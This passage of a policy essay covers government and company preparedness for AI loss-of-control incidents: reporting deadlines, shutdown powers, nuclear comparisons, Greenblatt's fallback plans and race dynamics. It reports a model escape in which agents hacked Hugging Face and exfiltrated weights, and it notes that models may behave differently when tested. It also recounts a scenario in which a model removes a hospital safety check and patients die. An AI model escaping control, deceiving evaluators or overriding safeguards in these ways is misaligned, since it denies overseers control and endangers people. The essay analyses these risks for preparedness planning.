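Governments mostly rely on developers to tell them when something goes wrong. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* compares the reporting duties in California, New York and the EU. The AI Kill Switch Act would add a federal reporting duty, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

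| Rule | Deadline for a report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
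| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | In committee |

Most of these deadlines are too long to help contain an escaped model. In the earlier example of a model whose copies doubled every 12 hours, the chance of removing them all fell from about two in three after one day to one in five after two. After five days there would be more than a thousand sites. Only the 24-hour deadline would leave a government a good chance of removing every copy, and it applies only when lives are at immediate risk, which may not be obvious when all anyone knows is that data has left a network. A sensible company would call for help sooner, but a company in a race may want to be sure before it tells anyone. The deadlines also generally start when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't cover the weeks when an escape goes unnoticed.

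It is also doubtful whether these rules would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Under California's law, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls also counts, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, and it is debatable whether a hacking test counts as a test designed to provoke such deception. The Kill Switch Act has a wider gap. Broadband Breakfast points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, although the attack that prompted the bill began in a test of an unreleased model.

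The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million, and New York can fine one up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The Kill Switch Act applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train.

Congress may also override the state rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits and risk disclosure. One of its sponsors published an outline in November that would leave in place any state law that is stricter than the federal one, but no new bill text has followed.

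### What outsiders can see

A government can test models itself instead of waiting for a report. On 2 June President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities within 60 days. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Companies can choose whether to take part. The order states that it does not authorise requiring a licence or approval for a model, according to the law firm blog Alston Privacy.

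The president was reluctant to go even this far. Fortune (2026) reported that he cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier draft, and that he told reporters he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. This is unusually direct evidence that fear of losing the race weakens preparation for an emergency, because he gave that fear as his own reason.

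Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under these rules, it can demand documents and access to a model, and fine a developer that refuses. China requires developers to register certain public AI services and pass a security assessment before launch, though the assessment mostly covers content, such as whether a model upholds "core socialist values".

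These arrangements mainly cover models that are on the market or about to reach it. California's law is a partial exception, because it requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries would help officials understand a company's plans, but they come much too slowly to catch an incident. Amodei reported in November that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic. They could notice an incident within hours, but they are private evaluators invited by one company and have no authority to stop anything.

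In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that detecting these incidents depended on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. They also point out that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. They want governments to track computing power as well, which could reveal a system running where it shouldn't be.

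### Who could order a shutdown

The strongest models come from American companies and run largely in American data centres. Other governments can remove such a model from their own markets, but usually only the United States could order the company to switch it off.

No American law clearly gives an official the power to make an AI company stop work. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and the Biden administration used it to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. But according to Lawfare, its main powers were designed for steel mills and tank factories. They are better suited to making a company produce something than to making it stop. When Lawfare wrote, the law had been extended only to September 2026.

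The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication" during a war or the threat of one. A government lawyer might argue that this includes a data centre, but nobody has tested the argument, and it is unclear whether an escaped AI system would count as a war or the threat of one. The fastest way to shut down a data centre would be to phone the company's chief executive and ask. That would probably work if the company agreed about the danger, but it might not if the company thought the government was overreacting and its rivals would keep running.

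The Kill Switch Act would fill much of this gap. Companies would have to be able to stop their systems, and the secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company that defied an emergency order would face a fine of $20 million a day. For a system that earned $500 million a year, the bill's minimum, each day's fine would equal about 15 days' revenue. But a system that earned $20 billion a year would make about $55 million a day, so its owner could pay the fine and still come out ahead by leaving it on, at least until a court intervened.

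The $500 million minimum could also exempt the newest and least understood models. A company must have earned that amount from the system in the previous year, which would be impossible for a new model if it counted as a new system. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January, but it was still in committee in late November. After enactment, the department would have 90 days to write the rules.

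Two other proposals would let the government act earlier. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block a release, in a bill that would also override state AI laws. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that outside testers found too dangerous, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. The aviation agency can act quickly because its powers are already settled. In January 2024 it grounded 171 Boeing jets the day after a panel blew off one of them in flight.

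Britain has broader emergency powers than the United States, though they aren't specific to AI. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make regulations that ban activities or allow officials to confiscate and destroy property. A senior minister can issue them alone if the usual procedure would take too long, so an order to close a British data centre could in principle come within hours. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. To use these powers in an AI incident, ministers would have to be convinced that it threatened serious harm which ordinary law couldn't prevent in time. The government didn't use them even in the Covid-19 pandemic.

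The AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission would normally evaluate the model first and might discuss remedies with the developer, which would probably take weeks. That is fast enough for a product whose dangers emerge gradually, but too slow for a system that is copying itself. Action against a data centre would be up to the country where it is located, under that country's emergency law.

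China could probably act fastest. Its regulators can suspend a public AI service, and its cybersecurity law allows officials to restrict communications in a region during a major security incident, with the State Council's approval. In 2009 the government cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months. Early in 2026 it moved quickly against OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had spread through Chinese companies and local governments. Regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises out of concern for data security, and China's national cyber response team warned that the agent might delete emails and production data by mistake.

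A quick decision still depends on officials hearing the truth early. In January 2020 the police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new virus. An engineer at a Chinese AI company might worry about the same treatment for reporting a danger.

None of these governments could recall an open-weight model. They could make websites remove it, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep running it. A withdrawal order for a model like Kimi K3 could therefore work only before the model is released.

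### What governments have adopted

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would cope with three AI emergencies. In one, a company's newest model speeds up the company's research tenfold. Evaluators fear that the model will soon be able to escape by hacking, but the company keeps using the model because it expects a less cautious competitor to catch up. Some employees are alarmed and don't know whom to call.

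The paper makes ten recommendations. The table shows what has happened to them, as far as is publicly known.

| Recommendation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular government interviews with developers' staff | No federal programme; METR can interview staff at Anthropic |
| A hotline staffed by experts on AI and national security | California takes incident reports; no federal equivalent |
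| Government inspectors inside companies | Only private evaluators, by invitation |
| An AI emergency unit | None |
| More briefings and training for officials | Some hearings and exercises |
| Plans with triggers for particular emergencies | A classified threshold that leads only to voluntary tests |
| Regular drills | RAND exercises, but no regular national drill |
| Protection of model weights | Left mainly to companies |
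| Clear duties for each agency | Three agencies share the testing; none has clear power to order a shutdown |
| International coordination | A US–China dialogue and incident channel, agreed in September |

The US government has made the most progress on the measures that require the least of developers. This fits the view that the race discourages preparation, but it isn't proof. Compulsory inspections may also have lagged because they would need a new law, and Congress is slow to pass even laws that nobody opposes.

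The California law would help the worried employees in the scenario because it protects staff who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities. An emergency unit would need more than a law. Congress required the White House to have a pandemic office, which Wasil and colleagues take as a model for the unit, but the Trump administration left it largely unstaffed in 2025.

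The gaps in planning are harder to see than those in the law. CNAS (2025) called the administration's AI Action Plan an ambitious foundation but a "high-level blueprint" that didn't specify who had the authority to do what. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The officials in the European exercises had the same difficulty a year later. According to The Future Society (2026), participants at an international meeting in Athens concluded that the capacity to respond "exists on paper only".

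China has the more complete set of documents. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and guidelines issued that September sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines aren't binding, and they mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security breaches, so they would help a company more with a hacked chatbot than with a model that had escaped.

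### What companies could do

Companies can act faster than governments because they control the machines. Taking a product offline is routine. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people soon after users complained about the results.

Suspending a model's internal use is harder, because the company's own research depends on the model. Suppose a company leads by three months and has ten false alarms a year, as in the earlier example. If each alarm halts its research for three days, the company loses 30 days, or a third of its lead. If someone can check each alarm within an hour, it loses at most ten hours. A company that wants its staff to act on alarms should therefore spend heavily on checking them quickly.

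OpenAI's plans after the attack include tighter limits on what research systems can access, automated monitoring of models' reasoning, and a centralised process for responding to incidents. The plan to centralise suggests that responsibility had been scattered, which may be why nobody connected the messages in May with the outage in July.

Companies can delay the theft or escape of a model's weights, its trained parameters, by limiting how fast data leaves their networks. The escaped model in the earlier example took about four and a half hours to send its copy. If the company had limited outgoing traffic from its research machines to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would have taken about 18 days. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025 as part of its stricter security measures. Such limits don't stop a person who carries a drive out of the building or a system that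 finds another route, as OpenAI's agents did.

If a copy gets out anyway, the company needs help from others. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Cloud providers could cut off the machines it was using, but only if the developer told them what to look for. Gruetzemacher notes that researchers have written a great deal about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do after it happens.

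Some companies have promised to notify the authorities, but usually about a model's abilities rather than accidents. Google DeepMind, for example, says it will share information with governments when a model reaches a critical level of capability. Officials would then know that a dangerous model exists, but not whether it has escaped. Broader promises have a mixed record. Of the twenty companies that agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, eight had not done so by the end of 2025.

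### The comparison with nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is an example of mature emergency planning. An American plant must be able to recognise and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the first clear readings. It then has 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities, and must tell the federal regulator within an hour of the declaration. Each of the four classes of emergency has its own response. Every plant rehearses with outside authorities at least every two years, and government inspectors work on site.

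At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators took almost three hours after the accident began to declare an emergency, partly because they misunderstood their instruments. Rules introduced after the accident specified which readings required a declaration, so operators no longer had to work out what was wrong before asking for help. AI companies could adopt similar rules now. For example, they could require a call within an hour of detecting an unexplained data transfer the size of a model, or agents sending messages through a program meant for storage, even if nobody knew the cause.

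A reactor accident is easier to plan for than a loss of control over an AI model. A damaged reactor stays where it is, so officials know whom to evacuate. It can't copy itself or behave better during an inspection, as an AI model might. Engineers can measure a reactor's temperature, pressure and radiation, but nobody can measure whether a model is about to escape human control. A reactor also runs for decades with few changes, so a plan rehearsed two years ago still fits it, while a leading AI company may replace its best model several times in two years.

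Nuclear power companies and AI developers also have different incentives to share information. Within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear power companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants and share lessons from near misses. Most were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers, and another accident at any one of them would have hurt them all. AI developers would also suffer from each other's disasters, but a developer that described a near miss in detail might show its rivals how its newest system works.

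## Fallback plans for different degrees of cooperation

Nobody knows how far rival developers and governments will cooperate as AI becomes more dangerous. A plan that depends on a treaty with China is useless if China won't sign, while a plan for one cautious company wastes an opportunity if governments are ready to act. Some researchers therefore rank their plans by how much cooperation each one needs. They try for the best plan and keep a worse one ready in case too few others join in.

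### Greenblatt's ranking

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, published such a ranking in October 2025, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The table gives Greenblatt's rough estimates of the risk that such systems take over.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Chance of this situation | Risk of AI takeover |
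|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government, which makes a longer American lead a top priority | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company, with little government help | Much of a lead of 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | 10 to 30 people at the leading company, with about 3% of its computing power | Almost none | 45% | 45% |
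| E | Hardly anyone | None | 15% | 75% |

Weighting these estimates by how likely he thinks each situation is gives an overall risk of about 38 percent. More than four fifths of that risk comes from D and E, in which the leading company does little about the danger.

The risk falls by 25 percentage points between Plans D and C but by only 6 between B and A. These figures may overstate how much more the leading company's attitude matters than a treaty, because they compare different situations and the plans may not cause the whole difference. A company is more likely to take misalignment seriously if its tests have already exposed the problem clearly, and clear evidence would also make the problem easier to fix. The figures also leave out war and the seizure of power by a few people, which are probably both more likely under Plan B, in which one country tries to stay ahead of the rest, than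 under a treaty.

### Pause, negotiate, then race slowly

Greenblatt also helped to write *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a deal between the United States and China. The group uses similar letters, but it treats the plans as steps to take in order. As Lifland describes them, the United States should:

1. pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious;
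2. try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, either the scenario's Plan A or the draft treaty that would ban superintelligence, which the group calls Plan S;
3. resume development only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens, and then go as slowly as it can without losing, while also slowing China down (Plan B).

In *AI 2040*, the two countries reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the scenario, who wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Even with the delay, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans have paid work, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

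Going much slower than this would also be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten points out that agreements eventually fail or expire. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. Countries could also use hidden chips to get ahead. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. But as chips and training methods improved, smaller and smaller machines could train dangerous systems, and inspectors would eventually be unable to find them all. Plan A therefore has to produce safe AI within a decade or two.

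Plan B leaves much less time for safety work. Suppose American companies need 12 months of work to reach a dangerous level of capability, and Chinese companies, seven months behind, need 19. If China keeps its present pace, the United States can spread its 12 months of work over almost 19 and still arrive first, which leaves nearly seven months for safety. If chip controls halved China's pace, China would need 38 months, and the United States would have up to 26 months to spare. That is within the one to three years that Greenblatt assumes, but 19 of those 26 months come from slowing China. Without the slowdown, even a government that cared a great deal about safety would have fewer than seven months for it.

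According to *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth. People therefore tend to compare Plan A, whose detail makes its weaknesses easy to see, with sketches whose weaknesses nobody has looked for. The group that proposed Plan A calls it only "the least bad plan we currently know of".

### Spending a lead

When a developer puts capability work aside to work on safety, its rivals close some of the gap. A developer that believes it is six months ahead can expect to spend four months on safety and still be two months ahead. But if its real lead is only one month, it will end up three months behind.

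How much of its lead a developer can spend on safety without falling behind depends on how accurately it can measure that lead. Suppose its best estimate is six months, with errors that follow a bell curve and are smaller than three months about two thirds of the time. It can spend only 2.2 months if it wants to be 90 percent sure of staying ahead. If the errors were a third as large, it could spend 4.7 months. Better information about rivals can be worth as much as a longer lead, provided the leader uses it for safety and not to judge how little safety it can get away with.

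The developer could also use its lead to pause for one month at a time, checking on its rivals after each month. This works if the developer can see their progress, but a rival may keep its best model secret. If the developer learns of advances three months late, its first three checks will not reveal any that the rival has made during the pause.

Four months of safety work would achieve more once AI systems could do much of the research. If they tripled its pace, four months would produce a year's work at today's speed. But a developer would have to train these systems first, perhaps before it knows how to control them. While it waits, it also risks losing its lead to theft, which would leave it no time for the safety work.

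A company may also lose less of its lead than it appears to. Anthropic's six-week training delay shortens its lead by less than six weeks, because the rest of its research continues.

### Several close rivals

When there is more than one rival, only the closest one matters. Suppose each rival is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to twelve months behind, regardless of how far behind the others are.

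| Number of rivals | Leader's average lead over the closest | Chance that a leader can spend four months and stay in front |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 67% |
| 3 | 3 months | 30% |
| 6 | 1.7 months | 9% |

The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so none of them can spend much time on safety by itself without being overtaken, even if China is nine months behind. A rule that slowed all of them equally would preserve their order and let them use the American lead over China for safety work. This is the main practical difference between Plans C and B, and it means that even a government with no interest in a treaty can make development safer.

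The AI Futures Project illustrates the problem in its scenario about competing AI systems. Three American companies are about a month apart in the race. A model made by NeuroMorph, one of the followers, removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4 to 9 percent. It still can't rule out that its next model is hiding faults, but it starts using the model internally because the leader, OpenBrain, is pulling away.

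NeuroMorph then merges with the other follower, and the president later makes OpenBrain sell most of its computing power to the merged company, which gives 20 percent to alignment and control. Although the United States has fallen behind China by then, safety gets a larger share because the American companies no longer have to race each other and officials share in the decisions. The percentages are invented, but the story shows how a merger can free resources for safety that no single company could spare.

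*AI 2040* is pessimistic about Plan C because it doesn't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down by itself to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

### A company that expects to be overtaken

A company that is falling behind can take more risks, merge with another follower, or give up the race and help the leader. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to help the leader if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first: "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but suggests a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

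A company's promise to stop competing and help the leader could do a lot of good. Suppose the leader is one month ahead of the second company and five months ahead of the third. If the second company stops, the leader's advantage over its nearest competitor grows from one month to five, and the leader also gains the second company's chips and researchers. But if the third company is only two months behind the leader, that advantage grows by just one month.

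It's unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise. In April 2026 it published a new set of principles that doesn't repeat the promise. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that the company will no longer step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website, unchanged, in late June, and the new principles contain no statement that they replace it. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, promises to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change. If OpenAI has dropped its best-known promise about the race, it ought to say so, and it could easily confirm the promise if it still means to keep it.

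The new text does include a weaker statement that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could lead to a joint pause, but the text sets no trigger for one and doesn't require OpenAI to give up its place in the race.

The company also has a principled reason to abandon its old promise to assist a rival. Altman now puts resisting the concentration of power first among OpenAI's principles, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, describes competition as a protection against such concentration. Helping the leader would remove a competitor just before AGI arrived. Whether OpenAI should do so depends on which is more dangerous, a reckless race or a single winner. The Charter also opposes concentrating power unduly, but the promise addresses only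 the danger of a race.

The trigger would be hard to apply. OpenAI would have to decide that a rival was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and was likely to succeed first. It has an incentive to misjudge each of these, because it would have to stop if all three were true. If the two were nearly level, each could say that the other should stop.

The terms needed to persuade a company to stop racing depend on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose the second company values winning at 100 and a disaster at −100, and has a 30 percent chance of winning if there is no disaster. The chance of disaster is 40 percent if it keeps racing and 15 percent if it stops. It then expects 0.6 × 30 − 40 = −22 from racing and −15 from stopping, so it should stop even if it gets nothing in return. Now suppose it believes these risks are only 10 and 5 percent. It expects 0.9 × 30 − 10 = 17 from racing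 and −5 from stopping for nothing, so the leader would have to offer it about 23 percent of the prize to stop. A worried company might keep a promise to stop without compensation, but a confident one would need a contract, and a contract between the two leading competitors might need permission under antitrust law.

### Whether preparing to race makes a race likelier

Some preparations for Plan B also help Plan A. Better security, chip tracking and evaluators inside companies are useful whether talks succeed or fail. But export controls and preparations for sabotage could make Beijing doubt that Washington wants a deal. Xiang Ligang has complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. The same complaint applies equally to the AI Futures Project.

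The same measures also give China a reason to sign. Suppose a deal is worth 6 to China if the United States keeps it and 0 if it cheats, while a race without a deal is worth 4. China should sign if it is at least 67 percent sure that the United States will keep its word. If American preparations reduce the value of racing to 3, China needs to be only 50 percent sure. If China was 60 percent sure before the preparations, they make a deal possible as long as they lower its confidence by less than 10 points.

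A government also has to consider what will happen if the talks fail and it has no fallback ready. On Greenblatt's figures, falling from Plan A to Plan D would raise the risk of takeover from 7 to 45 percent, while falling to Plan B would raise it only to 13. Suppose Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success if nobody prepares Plan B, and only a 10 percent chance if someone does. Without preparation, failure leads to Plan D, and the overall risk is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 45, or about 34 percent. With preparation, failure leads to Plan B, and the risk is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 13, or about 12 percent. In this example, preparing Plan B looks much safer, even though it cuts the chance of a deal by two-thirds.

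That calculation assumes that the government would use a longer lead for safety. It could instead widen the lead and keep racing, which would leave the risk at about 45 percent. If the chance of it slowing down were only 20 percent, preparing Plan B would give an overall risk of about 35 percent, slightly worse than not preparing. The two options break even when that chance is about 26 percent.

The objection to Plan B is therefore strongest against a government that talks about winning and says little about what it will do with the lead. President Trump's statements fit that description better than Amodei's do. A government could answer the objection by writing the slowdown into the same law as the measures that lengthen the lead.

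### Who declares that a plan has failed

In Lifland's sequence, the United States turns to Plan B when talks have failed and China "seems determined" to race. He doesn't say who would decide that these conditions had been met or what evidence they would need. American companies would have billions of dollars at stake in an early decision, while diplomats who had spent months on the talks might want to continue them too long.

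The pause also uses up the lead that Plan B would need. If the United States is seven months ahead and China keeps working during the talks, five months of failed negotiation would cut the lead to two months. The first agreement to limit American and Soviet nuclear missiles took two and a half years to negotiate. China could shrink the lead by letting the talks drag on, unless its companies depend so heavily on copying American models that they slow down too.

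A deadline would help, but if the date were fixed, China would know exactly how long it had to stall. Making the pause depend on progress that others can see would be better. For example, the pause might continue each month only if China had admitted inspectors to another group of data centres, and end if Chinese models came within three months of American ones. The president could decide, after taking advice from people who don't work for the companies, and have to explain the decision to Congress.

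Someone also needs the authority to move back to a more cooperative plan. A serious accident could make governments willing to do in a week what they had refused for years, though most discussions of fallback plans assume that cooperation will fall short. Astral Codex Ten cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and then follows whichever plan is ready. In the AI Futures Project's story of three companies, American leaders first seriously consider a joint pause with China after they shut down a dangerous model, but the technology to verify a pause doesn't exist yet. A government that has settled for Plan B should still pay for inspection tools, so that it can return to Plan A if the chance comes.

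### Promises that become costly

A company can easily promise to slow down and use up its lead when that moment is far off, because the promise requires no immediate sacrifice. Keeping the promise gets harder as the company gets closer to winning, and by then it may have new investors, larger debts and rivals that it trusts less. It may also have new evidence that the danger is smaller than it feared, or believe so because it is convenient.

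The record so far isn't encouraging. Anthropic made a unilateral commitment to pause, but gave it up before its models reached the stage it was meant for. OpenAI has left the stop-and-assist promise out of its latest principles. In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed its most advanced AI over an imminent safety concern. Both companies could have had good reasons to change their minds, and a promise that nobody can revise would be foolish in a field that changes so fast. But rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can revise alone when keeping it would be hard.

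Companies are more likely to keep small promises with clear terms. A company can observe Anthropic's 14-day wait without risking its place in the race, and anyone with access to its records can tell whether it has. Promises that depend on what rivals do are also easier to keep. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman said in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. Neither company has yet had to give up first place to keep its commitments.
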